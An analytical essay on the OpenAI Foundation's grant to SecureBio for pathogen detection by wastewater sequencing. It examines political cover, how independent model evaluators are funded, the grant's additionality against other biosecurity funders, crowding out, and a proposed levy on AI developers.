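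Even a small grant could do more harm than good, because its benefit may be small too. Suppose expected damage is 100 units from AI-assisted attacks and 200 from all other outbreaks, and the grant reduces both by 1 percent, preventing 3 units of damage. A rise of about 3 percent in the chance of an AI-assisted attack would cancel that benefit. Kaufman therefore needs to show that the grant would barely change OpenAI's behavior, and he probably can. OpenAI's biological risk ratings depend on what its models can do, which a faster sequencing laboratory in a few cities doesn't change.

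A reader pointed out that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to shield itself from liability, and doubted that reputation, law or conscience, the pressures Kaufman relies on, would stop the company from causing a disaster. Kaufman agreed that these pressures would not prevent very dangerous work unless they became much stronger. He believes that commercial competition already outweighs them, and he called the grant a rounding error by comparison. On this view, competition has already weakened OpenAI's safeguards about as much as it can, so the grant can do little to weaken them further.

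He also argues by analogy with virus hunting, the search for unknown viruses in nature, which he thinks visibly increases risk. If reducing a danger did more harm than good by making others complacent, he writes, he ought to support work that increased the danger and frightened them into acting, which he thinks would be a terrible idea.

The analogy is a good reply to anyone who opposes all outside defences because they might breed complacency. It doesn't answer the worry that OpenAI could use the grant in an argument, since the announcement would help the company there whether or not anyone is safer. A useless detection system could help that argument as much as a good one, at least until someone tested it.

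### The grant as political cover

Kaufman says his largest concern is that OpenAI could cite the Foundation's grant as proof that it was dealing with biological risk, and that outsiders might then press it less to do costly things that would reduce the risk more. He says philanthropy should not be "a license to act recklessly" and asks people to keep pressing OpenAI and its competitors to slow down. He thinks regulation matters even more, because no developer gains by slowing down alone.

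He doubts that the grant does much for OpenAI's image. SecureBio is "still a bit weird", he writes, since many people dismiss engineered pathogens as science fiction. He thinks the Foundation could have won more goodwill by paying for museum visits for children, rural ambulance services or repairs to storm-damaged schools. He is probably right about the general public, but the people who write rules for AI models are a different audience. Even a small grant can attract useful publicity. OpenAI's award to NTI, probably worth tens of thousands of dollars in cash, led to a headline in Scientific American about OpenAI funding research to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons.

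OpenAI had already made early warning part of its policy message two months before the grant, when it published a biodefence plan with "Building earlier warning systems" as the third of five pillars. A company lobbyist could present the detection project as evidence that the plan was working, even though the Foundation had paid for it. However, OpenAI also promises in the plan to advance "safeguards alongside capability", so it doesn't offer detection as a replacement for safeguards. The company can also point to its own programme, Rosalind Biodefense, which it presented as a way to give defenders an advantage. The grant may therefore add little to what the company could already say.

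The evidence of political cover would be stronger if a company representative cited the grant while opposing a rule on models, or if a legislator cited it as a reason to drop such a rule. Private meetings leave few records, so a lack of public examples would be only mildly reassuring.

SecureBio could reduce the risk by repeating that detection doesn't make weak safeguards acceptable. It comes close in its announcement, saying that the world will need defences that "don't depend on any single company's safeguards". A critic could read this as a warning about OpenAI, but OpenAI could also quote it in support of spending on outside defences.

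A reader wanted SecureBio to open every report with a call to slow or stop AI development. Kaufman agreed with the sentiment but said it didn't belong there, because people would dismiss a technical paper on influenza in wastewater that began by attacking AI companies. He has a point, since officials need technical advice from groups that don't campaign. But the same restraint makes a detection group more useful to AI companies as political cover. A company can cite the group's work without much fear that the next report will contradict the company's political argument, so others have to raise the objections.

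### The argument from the margin

The most general objection from readers was to Kaufman's way of deciding, which was to ask what would change if SecureBio took this grant. A reader replied that the whole AI race rests on this kind of reasoning. Each developer decides that if it holds back, a less careful competitor will go ahead, so it might as well stay in front. The race then continues even if all of them would prefer a slower one.

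Kaufman had reasoned the same way with his team, arguing that OpenAI stopping would not solve the problem while others pushed on. He told the reader that AI developers had generally thought about what would happen if they held back. He asked whether the reader thought they had predicted this wrongly, had failed to consider it, or should not have decided on that basis.

The comparison between SecureBio and the developers is unfair in one respect. A developer that builds a more dangerous model adds to the danger directly, and its excuse depends on a guess about its competitors. SecureBio is adding a defence, and any harm depends on how other people react. The reader conceded that the detection work was "straightforwardly good". Kaufman also estimated that doing without OpenAI-linked funds would have delayed the work by about six months.

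One version of the objection still holds, because many individually harmless decisions can cause harm together. Suppose legislators get frank advice on biological risk as long as at least five of 20 expert groups take no developer money. While ten groups remain unfunded, any one of them can correctly reason that accepting a grant will make no difference. If six of them accept at once, only four are left. Nobody knows whether biosecurity has such a limit or where it lies, but a group that considers only its own grant will not notice when the field approaches it.

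Kaufman asked how rejecting the grant would have led OpenAI to stop developing dangerous abilities. A single refusal almost certainly would not have. A shared rule against taking such money could do more, because each group would know that others were turning it down too. The rule could cover only the people who evaluate models, so that detection laboratories could still take the money.

### Evaluators that turn developer money down

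Some evaluators already limit the funding they accept. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its income comes mostly from charities and individual donors, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. Apollo Research also limits which payments it accepts, and it excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from any evaluation of that company.

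| Organisation | Payment for evaluations | Other support linked to developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None from AI companies | No donations from leading developers' employees, but large amounts of free model use |
| Apollo Research | Fair market price | No separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates |
| SecureBio | Costs covered for some assessments | OpenAI Foundation grant for detection; funding from Anthropic employees |

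Apollo and Kaufman seem to disagree about whether fees or gifts are riskier. Kaufman sees a fee as the closer tie because it goes straight to the evaluators. Apollo's rule suggests the opposite concern, that a gift makes the recipient feel indebted while a fee pays for a defined piece of work. Either could be right, depending on the amounts. A developer gains little influence from a small fee to an evaluator with many clients, or from a modest grant to a laboratory that never evaluates the developer's models.

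Refusing the money is expensive. Elizabeth Barnes of METR explained that the organisation needs researchers who might otherwise work for the leading developers, so it must compete with those companies for staff while finding the money for salaries elsewhere. Not every evaluator can do that. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and therefore vulnerable to becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess.

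METR is an interested party too. METR's *Why donate?* makes the sensible claim that independent funding helps make its research as accurate as possible, but it is also a request for money. METR has built its reputation on refusing developers' funds, so it gains when donors believe such funds corrupt research, just as SecureBio gains when they believe good rules can contain the problem.

An evaluator that refuses money is still not fully independent. METR receives in-kind support from the companies it studies, in the form of free model use, and it needed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to participate in a report on the risks of AI agents inside those companies. A detection laboratory is less dependent on AI companies' cooperation, because if it lost the OpenAI Foundation's money, it could still collect wastewater without OpenAI's permission.

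## Whether anyone else would have paid

Without the OpenAI Foundation, SecureBio would have needed another donor to pay for faster sequencing. The grant's additionality depends on whether another donor would have given money, how soon, and how much. Nobody can observe that, so the best available evidence is what other funders say they support, what they gave SecureBio before, and whether work had stalled for lack of money.

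All of this evidence can mislead. Funders publish their priorities mainly to guide new applicants, and may be more generous to organisations they already support. A past grant shows that a donor once valued the work, but the donor may have meant to fund only a trial. Idle equipment shows that money is short now, but an organisation can cause the shortage itself by expanding before it has raised the funds.

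A very rich donor can also change what other donors do. In March 2026, SecureBio (2026) wrote that it saw a way to get results in five days and, "with aggressive investment", eventually three, and was raising money for this. The Foundation made its award five months later. That delay doesn't show that other donors had refused, because SecureBio was already deep in talks with the Foundation, and a donor who knew this could sensibly have kept its money for something else.

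### What other funders support

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was the most likely alternative funder. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had already passed $150 million in 2026. The SecureBio grant would have taken 57 percent of the 2024 total but less than 12 percent of the 2026 total, so Coefficient could have afforded it. But staff time limits Coefficient more than money does, and it expects to keep rejecting good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

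In the spring of 2026, detection was not one of Coefficient Giving's main priorities. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) listed priorities that included protective equipment, clean indoor air, synthesis screening and rigorous evaluations of AI models, and put sequencing-based detection on a separate list of topics that Coefficient was "much less likely to fund". The main priorities did include campaigns for governments to pay for this kind of detection, so Coefficient apparently saw its value but preferred that someone else fund it.

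This doesn't prove that Coefficient would have turned SecureBio down. Coefficient left room for outstanding proposals on any topic, and it says it encourages organisations it already supports, which included SecureBio, to plan on a larger scale.

Some of Coefficient's money may also reach detection indirectly. Coefficient had recently recommended a grant for the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity to distribute, according to the July issue of GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter for people who work on catastrophic biological risks. That month, Blueprint's call for proposals, *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*, offered up to $5 million for better ways to find pathogens by sequencing. SecureBio helped develop the call, but Blueprint barred anyone who had contributed substantially in the final month from leading a project. Blueprint also expected to divide the money among several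 groups, so this call could not have replaced a $17.2 million grant to one laboratory.

Sentinel Bio, a charitable fund that helped pay for the laboratory trial of novices, focuses on keeping dangerous materials and information away from attackers. Its recent grants went to better DNA screening tools, a standard for checking the identities of DNA customers, and policy work at RAND, Johns Hopkins and NTI. It is also looking for other points where suppliers could control access, such as cloud laboratories and second-hand equipment, according to MATS's *Janika Schmitt*. A sewage-sequencing project would fit that strategy poorly, but NTI's work on AI and biology fits it well. This weakens the case that NTI needed OpenAI's small policy grant.

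The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced in July that it aimed to give $100 million through 2031 for security work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, or about $20 million a year for three large fields. The MacArthur Foundation gave $100 million over five years to Sentinel, a project that detects outbreaks in places with few resources, according to the Broad Institute's *Pandemic prevention system wins MacArthur Foundation’s 100&Change award*. The project is unrelated to Sentinel Bio's screening grants. The Gates and Temasek foundations are paying for cheaper pathogen sequencing in poorer countries through Grand Challenges, and Intercept, a new $500 million fund, aims to end respiratory infections.

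Governments fund pathogen detection mostly through their own programmes. UKHSA, Britain's public health agency, is using money from a government security fund to develop ways to find pathogens in wastewater. Britain also plans to bring sequencing to hospital bedsides and combine reports in a "UK Biothreats Radar", according to the UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026). The CDC, the American public health agency, already sequences wastewater and travellers' nasal swabs.

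Other American agencies have asked for related technology. Jia-Sobota's *Advancing Pathogen-Agnostic Diagnostics* explains that BARDA, which supports the development of medical countermeasures, wants diagnostic tests that can identify an unexpected pathogen. The University of Utah's *DTRA-MTEC RFP Announcement* (2025) describes a defence agency's request for proposals that included automated threat detection. But a diagnostic test for sick patients would not replace SecureBio's work, because it can't detect a virus that spreads through a city before anyone feels ill.

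| Funder | Scale | Main interests | Sequencing to detect unknown pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $150 million in 2026 | Protective equipment, clean air, safeguards, policy, training | Outside its main priorities |
| Sentinel Bio | Six organisations supported in its July 2026 update | DNA screening, access controls, AI policy | Not a stated focus |
| Hewlett Foundation | $100 million through 2031 | Security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing | Not a stated focus |
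| MacArthur Foundation | $100 million over five years | Outbreak detection where resources are scarce | Related work, mainly in Africa |
| Blueprint Biosecurity | Up to $5 million in this call | Detection methods and modelling | Yes, but in smaller awards |
| US government | Several programmes and calls | Diagnostics, monitoring, countermeasures | Yes, in CDC programmes |
| UK government | £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab, plus other programmes | Detection, vaccines, treatments | Yes, in Britain |

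The map helps explain why detection could be underfunded while biosecurity as a whole attracted far more money. The charitable funder with the largest budget in the table favoured other defences, and the public programmes had to serve their own laboratories and regions.

### Funders that vanished or cut back

Donors' plans can also fail. The FTX Future Fund, which drew its money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and committed about $160 million within months, some of it to prevent pandemics. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of its promises. Recipients who had hired people or turned down other money because of those promises were worse off than if the fund had never approached them.

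FTX is an extreme comparison because it was a fraud, but the OpenAI Foundation also holds most of its wealth in one young company. At the value in its tax filing, the foundation could lose half its wealth and still afford thousands of grants like SecureBio's, at least on paper. A more ordinary danger is that the foundation changes its priorities after SecureBio has built an operation that costs five times as much as its previous grant.

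The American government has cut spending in parts of the field. In August 2025 the health department announced that it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, or about 29 SecureBio grants. Scientists can design mRNA vaccines quickly against a new virus. AP's *MacArthur Foundation Awards $100M to Pandemic Prevention Group* (2025) notes that governments were also cutting global health spending when MacArthur made its award.

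Jordan and Yao (2025) reported that MacArthur's money would help keep the Sentinel project going despite cuts to its federal grants. Some of the $100 million may therefore pay for work that taxpayers used to fund. Its additionality could still be high, because that depends on what would have happened without the money, and some of the work might have stopped. Similarly, a developer's gift that only replaces a lost government grant can be fully additional, but it would add much less if officials had cut the grant because they expected the developer to pay.

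### Estimating the additionality of the SecureBio grant

SecureBio already had support from one large donor, Open Philanthropy, which lists three grants to it worth $8 million altogether. The closest precedent for the OpenAI Foundation's grant is the $3.43 million that Open Philanthropy gave in February 2025 to SecureBio's detection team, then known as the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO).

Most of that grant, $3.03 million, was for sequencing, according to NAO (2025). Another $350,000 was for better methods, and the team kept $50,000 in reserve in case it found something alarming. NAO planned three large sequencing runs a week for a year. Each run of that type yields about 25 billion read pairs, so the target was roughly 75 billion a week. SecureBio plans 80 billion a week under the new grant. The earlier target included runs at the University of Missouri, so the totals may not be strictly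 comparable. Still, another donor had already agreed to pay for sequencing on about this scale, so the OpenAI Foundation's grant mainly adds speed.

The laboratory's unused capacity supports the claim of need, but only for part of the grant. SecureBio attributed the unused capacity to the cost of supplies, so more money could produce more data without a new building. NAO had put the price of sequencing at under $1,000 per billion read pairs. At $1,000, sequencing 80 billion a week would cost $80,000, or about $4.2 million a year, which is a quarter of the grant. The rest has to pay for such things as staff, transport, automation and more swab collection, and unused sequencing capacity is weaker evidence that these needed funding.

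Small donors could not have filled the gap. NAO (2025) raised $17,000 in an autumn appeal, a thousandth of what the Foundation later gave.

Kaufman estimated that refusing OpenAI-linked money would have delayed the work by about six months. This modest figure deserves some weight, because a recipient who wanted to justify taking the grant would be tempted to say that nobody else would have paid. But he added that raising the money would have been extremely hard if SecureBio had also refused funds linked to other AI companies. He mainly meant funds from Anthropic's employees, but thought Coefficient should probably count too. Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic.

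The six-month figure therefore seems to assume that much of the replacement funding would have come from other people with a financial interest in AI. If so, SecureBio had an alternative that would satisfy someone who objects only to OpenAI, but satisfying someone who objects to all money from the industry would have meant doing much less.

The estimates below show how much of the planned work would not have happened during the grant's single year if the Foundation had refused. They assume that SecureBio spends the money evenly and that the other donors would have given these sums only if the Foundation had not.

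| What other donors would have done | Work lost during the year | Additionality |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient repeats its $3.43 million at once, and others supply the rest after six months | $6.9 million | 40 percent |
| Others supply the full amount after six months | $8.6 million | 50 percent |
| Coefficient repeats its $3.43 million, and nobody supplies the rest | $13.8 million | 80 percent |
| Nobody gives anything | $17.2 million | 100 percent |

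A range of 40 to 80 percent seems reasonable. Coefficient's stated priorities support the upper end, but its growing budget and Kaufman's own estimate support the lower end, which seems slightly more likely. The last case is hard to believe because Coefficient has supported the same organisation before.

The two lower estimates also depend on the period they cover. If other donors had paid after six months, SecureBio would have finished the same year's work within 18 months, so over two years the Foundation's money would have added no work. It would still have provided warning six months earlier and let later improvements start sooner.

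### Work that needs a developer

Sequencing supplies, masks and air filters work equally well whoever pays for them. Zaremba lists protective equipment and indoor air cleaning among the Foundation's interests, and both are main priorities for Coefficient. So a Foundation grant for a small mask project would be more likely than its detection grant to replace another donor's money. A national stockpile might be different, because it could cost more than Coefficient was willing to spend.

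Other work needs something that only a developer has, such as an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or records of how people try to misuse a product. Even then the developer doesn't have to fund the work, since a charity could pay an evaluator while the developer provided the model. The UK AI Biosecurity Lab divides the roles similarly.

Microsoft, for example, contributed expertise to DNA synthesis screening. In 2023 a team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, began studying whether AI protein design tools could be used to get past the software that DNA manufacturers use to check orders. Working only on computers, they found that the software could miss some redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. They worked with the software's makers and users to improve it before publishing their results in *Science* in October 2025. The improved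 software caught many more of the redesigned proteins, though not all.

Other scientists needed to be able to check the work, but publishing everything could have helped an attacker. Microsoft arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, to hold the sensitive data and code. IBBIS decides who may see them, with stricter conditions for more dangerous material. Microsoft also gave it an endowment to keep the arrangement running.

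The team used open-source design tools, so a university group with enough computing power and the trust of DNA manufacturers could probably have done something similar. Microsoft looked for the problem early, paid skilled people to work on it, and brought together companies that might not otherwise have shared their weaknesses with one another. It is impossible to know whether someone else would have found the gap as soon. An attacker could have found it too, so even a short delay might have been dangerous.

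Charitable money now supports related work. Blueprint Biosecurity cites the Microsoft study when it asks for tools that recognise AI-designed sequences. Sentinel Bio funds IBBIS and another organisation to develop checks on DNA customers, so IBBIS depends less on Microsoft.

The project also suited Microsoft. The weakness was in software that other companies relied on, so Microsoft could expose it without delaying or restricting its own products. A developer would give better evidence that it put safety before reputation if it spent as much on exposing gaps in its own safeguards and published the results. The endowment creates less of a conflict of interest than an evaluator's fee does, because IBBIS controls access to the research and doesn't have to judge whether Microsoft's models are safe to release.

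Developers can also offer political support. Altman and Amodei signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening of DNA orders, according to GCBR Organization Updates. OpenAI's biodefence plan had not asked for mandatory screening. Signing required little of the two companies, but some DNA manufacturers, which would do most of the screening, signed as well. That makes it harder to dismiss the letter as an attempt to push costs onto another industry.

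### Independent money for testing AI models

The gap-filling explanation is weaker for research on how to evaluate models, because independent funders want to pay for it. In September 2026 Hewlett gave Stephen Turner's team at the University of Virginia $3.4 million for its study of benchmark scores and practical ability.

The researchers plan to recruit about 150 students in fields such as biology, according to the UVA School of Data Science. They will randomly assign each student to write or correct laboratory instructions using either a leading AI model or web search. A contractor, Signature Science, will score the instructions and then try to carry them out in a laboratory, without knowing which students used AI. It will use only harmless organisms and standard cell lines.

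This design separates good advice from manual skill. In the trial that developers partly funded, novices did the laboratory work themselves, so a volunteer could receive correct instructions and still fail through clumsiness. In the Virginia study, professionals will do it for everyone. If the AI group's instructions work more often, the model's advice is the likely reason.

The study will still be fairly small. If instructions from web search worked 30 percent of the time and those from AI 50 percent, two groups of 75 would have only about a 70 percent chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Students working with harmless organisms also can't show directly what a trained attacker could do. But no developer is among the study's announced funders, and the team can test models already on sale without asking for special access.

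The same team will study whether it can remove risky knowledge from a model without damaging its useful abilities. If it can, legislators might ask developers why they hadn't done so. That could make developers reluctant to fund the research, though they might also welcome a cheaper safeguard.

Other independent funding is available. Coefficient wants to fund evaluations "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action if they trigger". One of its examples is a study of whether models can help experts with new pathogens, which would address a limitation of trials with novices. But the industry paid sooner, and the laboratory trial of novices began more than a year before Hewlett made its grant. Models improve so quickly that late results may describe a product nobody uses anymore.

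Independent funders can most easily replace developers' money in research that uses public models. They can't replace it in tests of unreleased models unless developers give the funders' evaluators access.

### Whether developer money drives out other donors

A developer's gift adds less if another donor withdraws in response, which economists call crowding out. Suppose Coefficient would have given $10 million for detection but gives nothing because the OpenAI Foundation has given $17.2 million. Detection then gains only $7.2 million. If Coefficient spends its $10 million on masks instead, biosecurity as a whole still gains $17.2 million. If it moves the money to farm animal welfare, another cause it supports, biosecurity gains only $7.2 million.

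Other funders have shown little sign of a general retreat so far. Coefficient's biosecurity giving more than doubled in 2026, the year the OpenAI Foundation made its SecureBio grant, and Hewlett started its new programme that July. Coefficient also wants organisations to grow now so that they can use a possible wave of new charitable money well if it comes. The Foundation may still have crowded out other funding, because Coefficient might have increased its giving even faster without it.

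Coefficient published its priorities months before the detection grant, so the grant can't explain why Coefficient ranked detection low. Coefficient might have known about the talks, but it could also have done so on the merits. Its next decisions would be better evidence. If it stopped supporting detection and cited the Foundation's money as the reason, that would be crowding out, though it might also be a sensible division of labour.

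Specialists may be harder to replace than money. The July newsletter that reported Coefficient's grants also advertised biosecurity jobs at Google DeepMind, Sentinel Bio and several nonprofits. SecureBio hired a researcher from WastewaterSCAN, another sewage-monitoring programme, before it received the Foundation's grant. If new money mainly moves specialists between similar projects or raises their salaries, the field gains less than the grant totals suggest. But higher pay could also attract scientists from outside biosecurity and expand the field after a few years.

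Developer funding could also do subtler harm by shifting what researchers study. Developers have reasons to prefer outside defences, or tests of models, over research into whether they should build the models at all. But independent donors are also moving towards AI. Coefficient and Sentinel Bio both fund work on AI and biology, so developers can't be the only cause of the shift. SecureBio was also working on detection before it first spoke with OpenAI.

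Every donor influences its grantees' work to some extent. Kaufman thought that without any AI-linked money, his team might have had to satisfy other funders by choosing work it considered less valuable. It would be more worrying if experts stopped criticising developers' safeguards and moved to defensive projects that developers were willing to fund. To detect that, researchers would need to record what organisations stopped doing after a grant as well as what they started.

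### A levy instead of gifts

A tax could make developers pay without letting them choose the recipients. For every $100 billion in revenue, a tax of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million, the most IFP wants the United States to spend each year on a federal detection system. Developers would get little credit for generosity because they would have to pay. Laboratories would not need developers' approval to renew a grant.

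Britain has made a similar change in gambling. Companies there used to give voluntarily to research, prevention and treatment for gambling harm, and critics said this gave the industry too much influence. In April 2025 the government introduced a compulsory levy, with public bodies directing the spending. The case for compulsory payment is stronger in biosecurity, because a gambling company's customers suffer much of the harm it causes, whereas a pandemic would mostly harm people who had never dealt with the developer and so couldn't protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere.

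Governments would choose which projects a levy funded, and a health department that had just ended 22 vaccine projects might not spend the money as biosecurity experts would like. Ministers could also use the levy to replace existing public spending. If it raised $100 million and they cut $60 million from other biosecurity programmes, the field would gain $40 million. Developers might also stop giving voluntarily, which would reduce the gain further.

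A levy on revenue would collect little from a developer that gave its models away, even if attackers found those models the most useful. It would also give public laboratories a reason to want developers' sales to keep growing. Legislators could instead set a fixed total and divide it according to the capabilities of each company's models, but that would give developers a new reason to dispute capability evaluations.

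Legislation also takes time, and SecureBio had unused capacity in 2026. Voluntary grants could continue while legislators designed a levy, as long as nobody treated the grants as a reason to abandon the levy. A levy could eventually replace developers' funding for sequencing, masks and clean air. It would not give evaluators access to unreleased models, so legislators would have to require that access separately.
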